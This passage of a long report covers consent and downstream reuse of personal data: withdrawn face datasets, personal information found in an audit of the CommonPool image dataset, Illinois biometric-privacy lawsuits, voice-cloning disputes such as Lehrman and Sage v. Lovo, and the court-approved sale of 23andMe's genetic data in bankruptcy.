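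The sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, included 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the full totals were probably about five times as high. Some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before April 2019. But an earlier post by the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers published after the takedown that used DukeMTMC data, many of them at leading conferences.

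Derivatives explain most of this continued use. Of the 73 uses of DukeMTMC data in 2020, only one was of the original dataset, while 63 were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped images that other researchers had made from it and that could still be downloaded. The original MS-Celeb-1M also remained available on file-sharing sites that Microsoft did not control.

The creators also gave researchers little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects, but in a letter to the student newspaper, which researchers in other countries were unlikely to see. The licences disappeared along with the two official websites, so people who still had the data could no longer easily look up its terms.

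Licence terms were often dropped the first time a dataset was reused. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on it. Only three kept the non-commercial condition, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use. A company could therefore download a trained model without handling the photographs or seeing Microsoft's terms.

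It was unclear whether this broke the rules, because the licence did not specify whether it covered trained models. The team looked at 14 online discussions. In one, a developer said that more or less everyone assumed data licences did not apply to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, said its lawyers thought such models might differ enough from the data to be used commercially, but that there was no official answer. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and it can't be used to estimate how many companies use such models.

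"Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship" recommends that dataset creators state whether their terms cover models, keep licences and withdrawal notices in a permanent archive, and review each access request individually when the data is sensitive. It also recommends that conferences require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. These measures would help with careless academics but would do much less about a company that trains a product in private, since it submits nothing to a conference and, unlike Everalbum, is under no order to delete its models.

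### From licensed albums to the whole web

DataComp CommonPool, with 12.8 billion captioned images, is much larger than the datasets in the Princeton study. An academic team released it in April 2023 for research on models that link images and text. The team took the image links from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, using snapshots from 2014 to 2022. Unlike IBM, the team did not select photos by licence. It released its table of links and captions under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use, but it had no rights in most of the images and so could not license them.

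In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) checked how much personal data the CommonPool dataset contains. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1% of it, about 12.8 million items. They used software to read text inside the images and to flag possible names, card numbers and similar details. The software made many mistakes, so they inspected the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

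The researchers found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates. They also searched for résumés by keyword, which produced 3,634 images they could download. Of these, 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake. They matched 168 of the 805 to a real person online, with at least three details in common. Scaling up from this sample gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents in the full dataset. Some documents listed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

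CommonPool's curators tried to protect people by supplying software that blurs faces as the user downloads the images, but the user can turn the blurring off. To test the software, Hong and colleagues ran another face detector on 100,000 random items and found 854 images of real people in which the software had missed every face. This suggests that the full dataset has 100 to 119 million such images. Most of the missed faces were tiny and hard to recognise, but some were clear, and 48 of the 854 images showed young children.

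The audit also tested, in effect, the safeguard Yahoo's team had relied on. Of the links that had worked when the curators built CommonPool in 2023, 21.4% failed two years later, about a fifth of those failures because the website refused access. So taking a picture down keeps it from some later users. But people had already downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than two million times, and the captions of the missing images remain in the table, sometimes with a person's name.

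The audit measures what is in the dataset and doesn't show that anyone has misused a particular passport or résumé. It is also unclear which commercial models were trained on CommonPool, since companies often keep their training data secret.

### The Illinois biometric law

American privacy law gave most people in these datasets few grounds to sue. The main exception was Illinois, which passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008. Pay by Touch, a company with many Americans' fingerprints on file, had gone bankrupt in 2007, and people worried that it would sell the fingerprints. Matthew Kugler, a law professor at Northwestern University, told The New York Times that this inspired the law.

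The act covers fingerprints, face scans and similar identifiers. Before a private organisation collects, buys or otherwise obtains one, it must tell the person in writing what it is doing, why and for how long, and get their written consent. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent. These rules apply to downstream buyers as well as the first collector, whereas the FTC's deception theory in the OkCupid case did not cover downstream buyers.

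Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue without waiting for a regulator or proving a financial loss. The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case over its photo-tagging feature. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one payment for repeated collection by the same company.

The New York Times estimated that MegaFace included photographs of between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois, and lawyers told the newspaper that the companies' combined liability could exceed a billion dollars. The University of Washington replied that it is a public body and that the act covers only private ones.

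The major lawsuits instead concerned IBM's dataset. The first, against IBM, began on 24 January 2020, according to *Class Action Accuses IBM of ‘Flagrant Violations’ of Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. IBM argued that the Illinois law exempts photographs. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported that the judge rejected this argument and let six of the eight claims continue. If the exemption had covered measurements taken from photographs, any company could have avoided the law by scanning pictures instead of people.

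Other suits followed against companies that had obtained the dataset from IBM. Microsoft and Amazon had downloaded it to see whether it would improve their products, then decided not to use it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). Both won in October 2022 because Illinois laws generally apply only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the companies had handled the data in New York and Washington state, according to IAPP's *Amazon, Microsoft granted summary judgment in Illinois BIPA lawsuit* (2022).

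Google won on the same point in March 2024. The judge held that the allegations, even if true, did not describe a violation in Illinois, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over Faceprint Database*. This is a serious weakness in a state law about data that crosses state lines. A downstream buyer usually has no dealings with the person in the photo, so that person's residence may be the only connection to Illinois.

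The judge let the plaintiffs refile some of their claims, and in October 2025 Google settled on undisclosed terms (MLex, *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set*, 2025). The cases against IBM and FaceFirst, a face-recognition company, had also ended by agreement (Inside Privacy, *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*). None of the five cases ended with a decision on whether a company needs a person's consent before downloading measurements of their face.

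## Voice recordings resold as synthetic voices

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, were in a better position to consent than the people in the Flickr datasets, whom nobody asked about face recognition. The actors asked the buyer what their recordings were for, got written answers and took payment. They allege that the buyer, a company called Lovo, sold synthetic copies of their voices anyway.

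### Lehrman and Sage v. Lovo

Lovo sold subscriptions to Genny, software that reads text aloud in a choice of voices. Some are clones, which reproduce a particular person's pitch, timbre and rhythm and can speak sentences that person never recorded. The trial judge, J. Paul Oetken, summarised the actors' allegations in *Opinion and Order* (2025). He had to treat them as true at that stage, and no trial has tested them since.

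Both jobs came through Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell their services. In October 2019 a user called "tomlsg", whom the actors identify as Lovo's co-founder Tom Lee, asked Sage for recordings. When she asked what they were for, the user said they were test scripts for radio adverts that "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She received $400. In May 2020 an anonymous user, whom Lovo's lawyers later identified as an employee, hired Lehrman to record for "research purposes only". At Lehrman's request, the user guaranteed that the scripts would be used only for that project. He received $1,200.

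In July 2023 the two actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating part of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had worked on the podcast, confirmed that the narration came from a paid Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling the voice as "Kyle Snow". Sage then found a clone of her own voice, "Sally Coleman", and learned that Lovo had played one of her original recordings alongside the clone in a 2020 pitch to investors.

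When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had made both characters from the Fiverr recordings and that its use was "fully permissioned". It also said that sales were negligible and that it had removed the voices, but the actors say the voices stayed available. In July 2024 Lovo told the court that the actors had not plausibly shown the voices were theirs and not computer-generated, according to Law360's *Lehrman et al v. Lovo, Inc*. That argument is hard to reconcile with Lovo's earlier statement that it had made the characters from the Fiverr recordings.

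### The July 2025 ruling

Oetken let the contract claims proceed. New York requires a written record of any agreement that cannot be completed within a year. A promise never to use a recording for anything else has no end date, so it had to be in writing. Lovo argued that the Fiverr chats left out important terms and did not identify the parties. Oetken found that they covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use, and that a screen name can serve as a signature. He also noted that if neither the chats nor Fiverr's terms of service were binding, Lovo would have had no right to use the recordings.

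The actors' claims under New York's Civil Rights Law also survived. The law forbids anyone to use a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law doesn't cover digital replicas of living people, because lawmakers had added a section on replicas of dead people in 2021. Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had held in 2018 that a computer-generated image can count as a person's portrait. Lovo's use of invented names for the voices did not defeat the claims either. The one-year time limit was a more serious obstacle, since Lovo had published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claims continue because Genny keeps producing new clips, which may restart the time limit.

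Sage could also sue for copyright infringement over the original recording in the investor pitch, and both actors could go ahead under New York's consumer-protection law over what Lovo had told its subscribers. The other claims failed, for different reasons:

- Trademark: federal law protects a voice that tells customers who is behind a product, but these actors' voices are mainly the product itself.
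- Copyright in the clones' output: the Copyright Act allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds of an old one.
- Copyright in training: the complaint never explained what training a model involves, so Oetken dismissed this claim but let the actors try again.
- Fraud: the alleged lie was the promise about use, which belonged in the contract claim, and New York's fraud damages cover only money actually lost.
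- Unjust enrichment, conversion (taking someone's property) and unfair competition: the Civil Rights Law displaces such claims over the use of a person's identity.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim, according to *lerhman v lovo* on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The claim had not gone to trial when Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy on 27 May 2026. In Chapter 7, a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) states that the filing automatically halted lawsuits against the company and any attempt to take control of its property. Oetken paused the case the day after the filing.

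Lovo listed assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). Those liabilities can hardly include much for the actors' claims. Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that court filings list the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, meaning that creditors should expect little or nothing. Even if the actors win, they may collect very little.

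### Recordings that travelled further

Unlike Lehrman and Sage, who had dealt with the company that cloned their voices, Bev Standing made her recordings for a different organization. In 2018, the Canadian voice actor recorded about 10,000 English sentences for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese state-backed research body, to use in translations. She later heard her voice reading captions on TikTok, sometimes in videos with "foul and offensive language". According to a report reproduced in The Financial Gazette's *Actor sues TikTok for using her voice in viral tool*, she told the BBC that nobody had permission to resell the recordings or use them in other applications.

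Standing sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in May 2021. Within weeks TikTok switched to a different voice without explaining why, though existing videos kept the old one. The two sides settled that September on undisclosed terms, and her lawyer called the settlement an "amicable resolution", according to Know Your Meme's *TikTok Settles Its Lawsuit With Original Text-to-speech Voice Actress*. Nobody had explained how TikTok obtained the recordings, according to an analysis from York University. The terms of her contract with the institute were not public, according to Goodmans' *TikTok Allegedly Used Canadian’s Voice for Narration Feature Without Permission*, so it is unclear whether the institute broke a promise to her.

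Tech Newsday's *AI voice cloning threatens livelihoods of voice actors, others* reports that the British actor Greg Marston recorded a session for IBM in 2003 and gave permission for its use, assuming that IBM would play his words as he had spoken them. IBM later sold the voice to websites, and Marston came across a clone called "Connor" on the Wimbledon tennis site. The account is brief and includes no reply from IBM. IBM Research's *Training a customer service bot to sound more human* does not mention Marston, but it describes how the company made other voices from its older studio sessions sound more natural by converting them to neural networks.

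Cloning also needs much less audio than it used to. In the Chinese newspaper report *配音员被AI“偷走”声音之后* (黄, 2026), a speech specialist says his team once needed a week of recording to synthesise a celebrity's voice, but one sentence is now enough. Almost any old voice recording could therefore be used to make a clone, including those that were too short for this when the speaker agreed to make them.

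Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter recorded her voice for the Swedish speech company ReadSpeaker in 2021. *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* (Claridge, 2025) reports that ReadSpeaker sold the recording to ScotRail, Scotland's state-owned train operator. In May 2025, Potter told The Independent that she had not known her voice had become "Iona", the AI announcer on ScotRail's trains, and that she felt "violated". ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with her covering the use of her voice and had addressed her concerns with her lawyers several times. ScotRail said it had "no plans" to remove Iona, according to Classic FM's *Voiceover artist Gayanne Potter urging ScotRail to remove her voice*.

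By August ScotRail had changed its mind after what *Scotrail to replace controversial AI announcer* (Villegas, 2025) described as significant backlash. In December it launched an announcer with the voice of an employee, Vannessa Sloan. ScotRail again worked with ReadSpeaker and called the new system "ethically produced", according to Rail Technology Magazine. Potter got Iona replaced through publicity, and no court had to interpret her contract.

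### Who can sue whom

Privity of contract gets in the way of people like Potter. Under this rule, only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it, and it binds only them. If an actor records for a speech company, which sells the voice to a railway, there are two contracts, and the actor is a party to only the first. If the speech company breaks a promise to the actor, the actor can sue it. The railway promised the actor nothing. It may have promised the speech company to use the voice only on trains, but only the speech company can normally enforce that promise, and it may not want to sue a customer.

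One exception is for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders who can enforce a contract because the parties meant to give them a right under it. For example, the speech company's contract with the railway could state that the actor may enforce the limits on use. In American law, an outsider who benefits only by accident cannot enforce the contract. English and Scottish statutes also allow outsiders to enforce terms in some circumstances, but commercial contracts often exclude this with a standard clause.

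Publicity rights do not depend on privity. They let a person control the commercial use of their identity, and because they come from statutes or court decisions, they can bind companies that never dealt with that person. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired someone to imitate her voice. New York's Civil Rights Law gives a similar right to people who are not famous. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported that a judge in California had let the broadcaster David Greene's lawsuit over a voice in Google's NotebookLM go ahead. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that Google and Meta had asked federal judges to dismiss suits by book narrators and others who allege that the companies used their voices to develop AI.

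These rights vary widely by country. Britain has no general publicity right, and the campaign Save Our Voices Now (2026) wants a law that would give people ownership of their voices and require AI developers to prove consent. Its supporters include the actors Hugh Bonneville and Nicola Coughlan, according to *Matt Lucas among stars calling for law to protect against AI* (Ben-David, 2026).

China's Civil Code protects voices in much the same way as portraits. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had passed from a media company to a software company, which turned them into a synthetic voice. The court ordered those two companies to pay her 250,000 yuan but did not make the later resellers pay damages, because it found they were not at fault. Other buyers now use the same argument. 黄 reports that the dubbing artist 沈安宇 (Shen Anyu) complained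 to a video platform about accounts using clones of his voice. The account holders said they had bought the voice elsewhere as "good-faith third parties", and the platform stopped processing his complaint. One user had paid 688 yuan for lifetime use. A local lawyer advised Shen to give up because a lawsuit could cost tens of thousands of yuan and might fail.

Consumer-protection law also helped Lehrman and Sage. Lovo told subscribers they were getting full commercial rights to the voices. Oetken held that this could mislead them, because a subscriber who used a clone commercially in New York might be breaking the Civil Rights Law too. Although Lovo made the statement to subscribers, the actors could sue over it as competitors who had lost customers. Oetken's reasoning also suggests that the actors could still sue subscribers directly, since Lovo's bankruptcy halts only cases against Lovo.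 But tracing the subscribers would be expensive, and each might owe very little.

### Purpose-bound and open clauses

Unless the parties agreed otherwise, Fiverr's terms let the buyer of a voice-over use it "forever and for any purpose" except in certain kinds of advertising. Lovo argued that this covered training Genny. Oetken thought the chats had plausibly overridden those terms, so the contract claim depended on questions each actor had happened to ask before sending the files. An actor who had delivered the work without asking might have had no contract claim over the training.

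The 2025 legal commentary *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (right of publicity) treats the case as a reminder of "the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ". A company can protect itself from them by asking for every right at the outset.

A purpose-bound clause might read: "The Company may use the recordings only for the museum audio guide described above. It may not make a synthetic voice from them. It may transfer them only to a buyer that first signs an agreement with the Speaker accepting these limits."

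An open-ended clause might read: "The Speaker permits the Company and anyone it chooses to use the recordings and the Speaker's voice, permanently, for all uses in any media now known or later invented."

| What happens | Purpose-bound clause | Open clause |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes a clone | The speaker can sue it for breach | Allowed |
| It sells the recordings to a software firm | Allowed only if the firm signs with the speaker | Allowed without telling the speaker |
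| The software firm licenses a clone to a railway | The speaker can sue the firm under their own agreement | Allowed, and the written consent probably defeats a publicity claim as well |
| The first company goes bankrupt | The speaker can still enforce the firm's agreement | The speaker has no breach to claim for |

The required signature is the most important part of the purpose-bound clause because it creates a contract between the speaker and the next buyer. If the company sells the files without getting one, the speaker can sue the company but must again rely on publicity rights against the software firm. Even a well-drafted clause can therefore fail when the first buyer is dishonest or has no money.

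The open clause puts the risk of unforeseen technology on the speaker. Someone who accepted a small fee in 2003 for "all uses in any media" could not have accounted for a clone that would compete with them twenty years later. A clause can still be disputed if it covers "the recordings" but not "the voice". The Beijing court held that owning the copyright in a recording did not entitle the media company to license the speaker's voice for AI use.

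California and New York have limited these clauses for new performances since January 2025. A clause is unenforceable if it lets a company use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done, lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union negotiating for the person. "All uses in any media" is probably too vague, while "railway announcements" is probably specific enough. "Commercial text-to-speech products" is a less clear case, because customers can make the voice say almost anything.

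## 23andMe's genetic data in bankruptcy

In 2023, hackers obtained personal data about roughly seven million customers of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. Those customers were the company's main creditors when it filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025. To raise money for them, 23andMe proposed to sell a business built on its customers' genetic data.

### Why a bankrupt company sells its data

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes an estate, a pool of assets for paying its creditors. In Chapter 11, which 23andMe used, the company's managers usually stay in charge while they reorganise or sell the business under a judge's supervision. They have a duty to get what they reasonably can for the assets, and a customer database may be one of the few assets of a failed company that buyers want.

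In *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the law professor Brook Gotberg (2025) explained that when a company breaks its privacy policy, its customers gain a claim against it that ranks equally with ordinary unsecured debts. This helps customers very little in practice, because they can rarely put a figure on a loss of privacy, whereas a supplier can prove what it is owed. Gotberg expects an insolvent company to break whichever agreements cost it least to break, and a privacy policy is often the cheapest.

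### From Toysmart to the 2005 rules

The failed toy shop Toysmart settled the FTC's lawsuit over its customer list in July 2000. The settlement allowed it to sell the list only with the rest of the business, to a company in a related market. The buyer would have to keep Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' express consent before using the old data in new ways. Many state attorneys general thought these terms were too weak, and the bankruptcy judge declined to approve conditions before there was a buyer. In early 2001 a subsidiary of Disney, which owned most of Toysmart, paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed, so the creditors got some money without the data being sold.

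Congress wrote a version of the settlement into bankruptcy law in 2005. A Law Journal Newsletters article (2006) by the lawyer who drafted the text traces it to a 2001 bill, the Privacy Policy Enforcement in Bankruptcy Act. The text amended section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, which covers sales of a bankrupt company's property, and added section 332, which created the privacy ombudsman. Both sections protect information that people give when they get something for personal or household use, so they mostly don't cover employees' messages.

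Section 363(b)(1) takes a court through four steps:

1. The court asks whether the company had told customers of a policy against transferring their personal information to unaffiliated parties, and whether that policy was in effect on the day of the bankruptcy filing. If not, the section adds no restriction.
2. If there was such a policy, the court asks whether the sale is consistent with it. A policy may forbid most transfers but allow some. If the sale fits, the company does not need an ombudsman.
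3. If the sale departs from the policy, the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint an ombudsman before the court can approve it.
4. After a hearing, the court may approve the sale if it has considered the "facts, circumstances, and conditions" and finds that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

Under section 332, the ombudsman can tell the court what the privacy policy means, how much privacy consumers might gain or lose, the sale's potential costs and benefits to them, and which alternatives would do less harm. The ombudsman provides this information to help the court but cannot veto the sale, which the judge decides on under section 363.

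The ombudsman may have as little as a week to do the review. Gotberg points out that the estate pays for it with money that would otherwise go to creditors, so they have a reason to keep the review narrow or avoid it.

The electronics chain RadioShack tested these rules in 2015. It had data on about 117 million customers and had told them it would not sell their personal information. Texas led a group of states that objected to the sale, and the FTC suggested conditions based on the Toysmart settlement. After mediation, the buyer, General Wireless, accepted several limits:

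- it took email addresses only for customers who had been active in the previous two years
- it received seven of about 170 fields of data on purchases, and no card numbers, telephone numbers or dates of birth
- customers got an email and a chance to opt out before their addresses moved
- it agreed to follow RadioShack's privacy policy.

The sale went ahead despite RadioShack's promise, but the promise greatly reduced what the buyer got. General Wireless paid $26.2 million for the brand and the data, and went bankrupt two years later.

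### How a business-transfer clause removes the ombudsman

Section 363(b)(1) restricts the sale of customers' personal data only if the company's privacy policy prohibited its transfer. If the policy also has a business-transfer clause, the sale usually complies with it and doesn't require an ombudsman. An ombudsman is therefore most likely to review the sales of companies that made the strictest promises.

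23andMe had included such a clause in every version of its privacy statement since 2007, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion*, in which Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale. The company added the word "bankruptcy" to the clause in 2022. Some early versions of the statement included a summary telling customers that the company did not sell information about individuals without their explicit consent. Until December 2022, 23andMe also told Californians in bold type in a separate notice that "we do not sell your Personal Information". It dropped that sentence when it extended the notice to other states.

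Walsh ruled that only the formal document counted as the company's "policy", in the version current on the filing date, because courts use the policy mainly to decide quickly whether they need an ombudsman at all. He rejected the ombudsman's argument that each customer's policy should be the one in force when they joined, and that it should include the company's wider assurances on its website and blogs. Walsh's rule is practical, but it lets a company delete an awkward promise shortly before it files. He accepted that this was an "invitation for mischief", a phrase he borrowed from the legal scholar Christopher Bradley, but thought the worst likely result was that no ombudsman would be required, and a court could still appoint one.

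A late change to a privacy policy might still count as deception, as in the FTC's case against Gateway Learning. But the states that fought the 23andMe sale did not pursue that objection, so Judge Walsh did not rule on it.

### The argument over an ombudsman

23andMe initially told the court that it didn't need an ombudsman. Its lawyer, Grace Hotz, cited the company's extensive privacy policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bankrupt 23andMe's DNA Data Gets Sale Nod as Concerns Linger*. White and Williams, a law firm with a lawyer who has served as an ombudsman, noted that this argument had a legal basis. But the argument did little to reassure customers, and state regulators were telling them how to delete their data.

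On 31 March the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the US Trustee that any buyer should have to keep 23andMe's promises about privacy and security. This was, in effect, one of the Toysmart conditions. He did not ask the Trustee to stop a sale.

The company then proposed a "customer data representative", a post it had invented. The representative would do some of an ombudsman's work but would not be fully independent of 23andMe. Texas, supported by other states, asked the court for an ombudsman instead. 23andMe gave in the day before the hearing, and the US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a privacy scholar at Washington University in St. Louis.

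Under the agreement, Richards was to examine more than section 332 lists, including the security of 23andMe's systems and the buyer's. Guerrini and McGuire (2025) suggested that he also ask about the buyer's position on investigative genetic genealogy, in which police compare an unknown person's DNA with a database to find relatives and can use a match to trace someone who never took a test.

### Richards's report

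Richards filed a report of more than 200 pages on 11 June 2025. According to *23andMe Bankruptcy*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he thought it "highly unlikely" that a typical customer had understood what the privacy statement said about a sale in bankruptcy. The company had revised the statement 22 times since 2007, and many customers rarely logged in. It had also promised customers, much more prominently, that they controlled their genetic information. He could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's policies or would comply with other laws.

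The privacy ombudsman's main recommendation was that 23andMe obtain each customer's separate and affirmative consent before transferring their data, whether or not the law required it. If the court would not order that, he recommended letting the buyer take the data but not use a customer's records until that customer agreed. His third and weakest option was to make sure customers actually received notice of the sale and of their right to delete their data. The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data* reported that he based his advice partly on messages from worried customers.

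Richards also wanted the buyer to promise not to use the data against customers' interests. He proposed rules for customers who had died, such as letting their next of kin delete an account.

Loeb & Loeb called the report "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". The firm saw no evidence that consumers regard a sale in bankruptcy as different from a merger, and complained that Richards had not considered a buyer that keeps all the old promises. The first point is fair, since 23andMe's clause had always covered a sale of assets. The second is less convincing, because a promise to keep the old policy does not settle who should hold the data. Richards also wrote before the final round of bidding, when 23andMe's chosen buyer was still a drug maker.

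### The bids

Seven bidders took part in an auction that began on 14 May with an opening bid of $52 million. Regeneron Pharmaceuticals won with $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit, came second with $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and its chief executive until the bankruptcy, had set up and funded TTAM to buy the company.

After the auction, TTAM offered $305 million. Regeneron objected to the late offer but agreed to a final round on 13 June, then did not bid again. TTAM's win meant the data would go to a nonprofit with a familiar founder, which made the sale easier to defend.

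### The state genetic-privacy laws

More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. Their joint filing described 23andMe's business as "the collection and monetization of human genetic data" (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2025). Many then settled or dropped their objections, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale. The Missouri Attorney General's Office credited the coalition with securing stronger privacy terms.

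These five states have similar laws for companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers. Such a company must get a customer's separate express consent before it transfers or discloses their genetic data to a third party. Ticking a box when opening an account does not count. The laws make an exception for service providers, such as a laboratory that processes samples.

23andMe and TTAM first argued that they could ignore these laws. Section 363(b)(1) mentions other laws only in the step after an ombudsman is appointed, so in their view a company whose policy allowed the sale never had to consider those laws.

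Walsh rejected this argument, which he thought no court had considered before. Under 23andMe's reading, he reasoned, even if a state barred businesses from selling customer records to convicted identity thieves, a bankrupt company could sell to them as long as its privacy policy was loose enough. A company with a partly restrictive policy could also ignore state law, while a company with no policy could not. His ruling means that a business-transfer clause can remove the requirement for an ombudsman but does not exempt the sale from state privacy law.

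The precedent this case sets may matter more than its result. Walsh knew of only one other bankruptcy sale of genetic data under section 363, by the testing company Invitae in 2024, and nobody in that case had objected on privacy grounds or asked for an ombudsman.

### Whether the sale was a transfer

The states' laws apply only if someone transfers or discloses data. The contract with TTAM, Wojcicki's nonprofit, let 23andMe choose among three structures for the deal, all of which would leave TTAM in control of the same business.

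| Structure | What happens to the data | Does state law require consent? | Do TTAM's extra privacy promises apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | 23andMe sells it to TTAM or a company TTAM chooses | Most likely | Yes |
| "Equity Toggle" | 23andMe sells it to its own new subsidiary, then sells the subsidiary to TTAM | No, Walsh held | Yes |
| "Plan Toggle" | It stays where it is, and TTAM becomes the owner of the reorganised 23andMe | No | No |

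23andMe chose the Equity Toggle on 14 June, the day after TTAM won. Under this arrangement, the company would create a subsidiary, Newco, and sell it the data and nearly everything else for a promissory note. TTAM would then buy Newco.

Walsh found a transfer from 23andMe to Newco but no disclosure, because the same employees would have access to the data as before. He then had to decide whether Newco was a "person" or, in California's wording, a "third party". He concluded that legislators could not have meant these terms literally, because a testing company could then need every customer's consent before it let a new employee see genetic data, or before it moved Californians' records into a subsidiary with better encryption. Under his reading, a company could share data with a subsidiary to keep the business running, but not, for example, with one that marketed drugs.

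The second step needed no consent either, because none of the laws restricts who may own a testing company. The states asked Walsh to treat the two steps as one. "It has always been a sale of DNA to a third party," California's lawyer Bernard Eskandari told the court (Insurance Journal, 2025). Walsh replied that this argument did not help, because the parties could reach the same result in three ways, which the laws treated differently.

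California had the better argument about Newco. 23andMe created Newco to sell it, whereas the subsidiaries in Walsh's examples stay within the company and the parent remains responsible for them. But winning that argument would have achieved little, because the Plan Toggle would have moved no data. The gap in these laws is that they regulate transfers of data but not changes of ownership. Walsh suggested that legislators may have left ownership changes unregulated so that young companies could still raise money by selling shares.

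Texas also relied on its own law, which gives people a property right in their DNA samples and test results, including "exclusive control" over disclosure. Walsh held that a person exercises control by doing something, such as deleting an account, and that the sale left Texans free to do so. On this reading, the property right works much like an opt-out.

### Why the judge did not require consent

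Walsh still had to consider whether to make consent a condition of the sale, as Richards had recommended. He agreed that this would protect customers well, but gave three reasons against it.

First, Walsh thought the sale would change little for customers, who would deal with the same business and staff under the same policies. Second, TTAM might refuse to close at that price. Wojcicki testified that customers in California and Texas alone equalled about three years of the company's growth. Third, 23andMe could avoid the condition by using the Plan Toggle, and customers would then lose TTAM's extra promises and still not be asked for consent. The company estimated that using the toggle would cost at least $20 million, a figure Walsh found plausible although the evidence did not directly support it.

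TTAM's promises gave customers some protection. It agreed to let them delete their data and leave research permanently, to keep personal information from insurers, and to follow privacy laws that might otherwise exempt a nonprofit. It also accepted limits on future sales and mergers, and promised an advisory board and two years of identity-theft monitoring. White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale* adds that TTAM would continue 23andMe's policy of licensing aggregate data to researchers at universities and other nonprofits.

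The third reason is the strongest, but it also shows how weak customers' position was, because the company could reject the main protection Richards proposed by threatening to use a structure that protected customers even less. Walsh called Richards's proposed duty to customers "creative" but said he could not create the system needed to enforce it, and suggested that Richards take the idea to legislators. Walsh approved the sale on 27 June.

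### Deletions and appeals

About 1.9 million customers, roughly 15% of the total (Fortune, 2025), deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the June hearing. That is a very high response for an opt-out, and news coverage and the states' warnings helped drive it. Walsh treated the deletions as evidence that customers had received enough notice.

It is weaker evidence of what the 85% who did not delete their data wanted. Walsh acknowledged that some people could not delete their data because they had lost their login details, ignored the emails or died. Richards's first proposal would have kept those people's data out of the sale, but under the rule Walsh applied, it went to TTAM.

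California tried to pause the sale while it appealed. This mattered because section 363(m) of the Bankruptcy Code largely protects a good-faith buyer from having a completed sale reversed, unless a court had paused it. A federal district court paused the sale for three days, then refused on 10 July to extend the pause by more than one day. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* reported that Judge Matthew Schelp doubted California could appeal, since it had not shown that the sale harmed its people. The federal appeals court also refused to pause the sale, which closed that month, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*.

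In August, California dropped its appeal over the pause but continued to challenge the approval itself (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe’s Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). In September, the state asked the district court to undo the sale (Geoghegan, *23andMe's Ch. 11 Sale Flouted State Privacy Law, Calif. Says*, 2025).

### What the money paid for

Walsh approved the sale partly because it would provide compensation for victims of the 2023 breach, who otherwise had little to draw on except some insurance. By July 2026 he had authorised payments of $46.75 million from a fund for most American customers' claims, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). That is less than $7 for each of the 6.9 million people affected, although only those with claims on the fund share in it.

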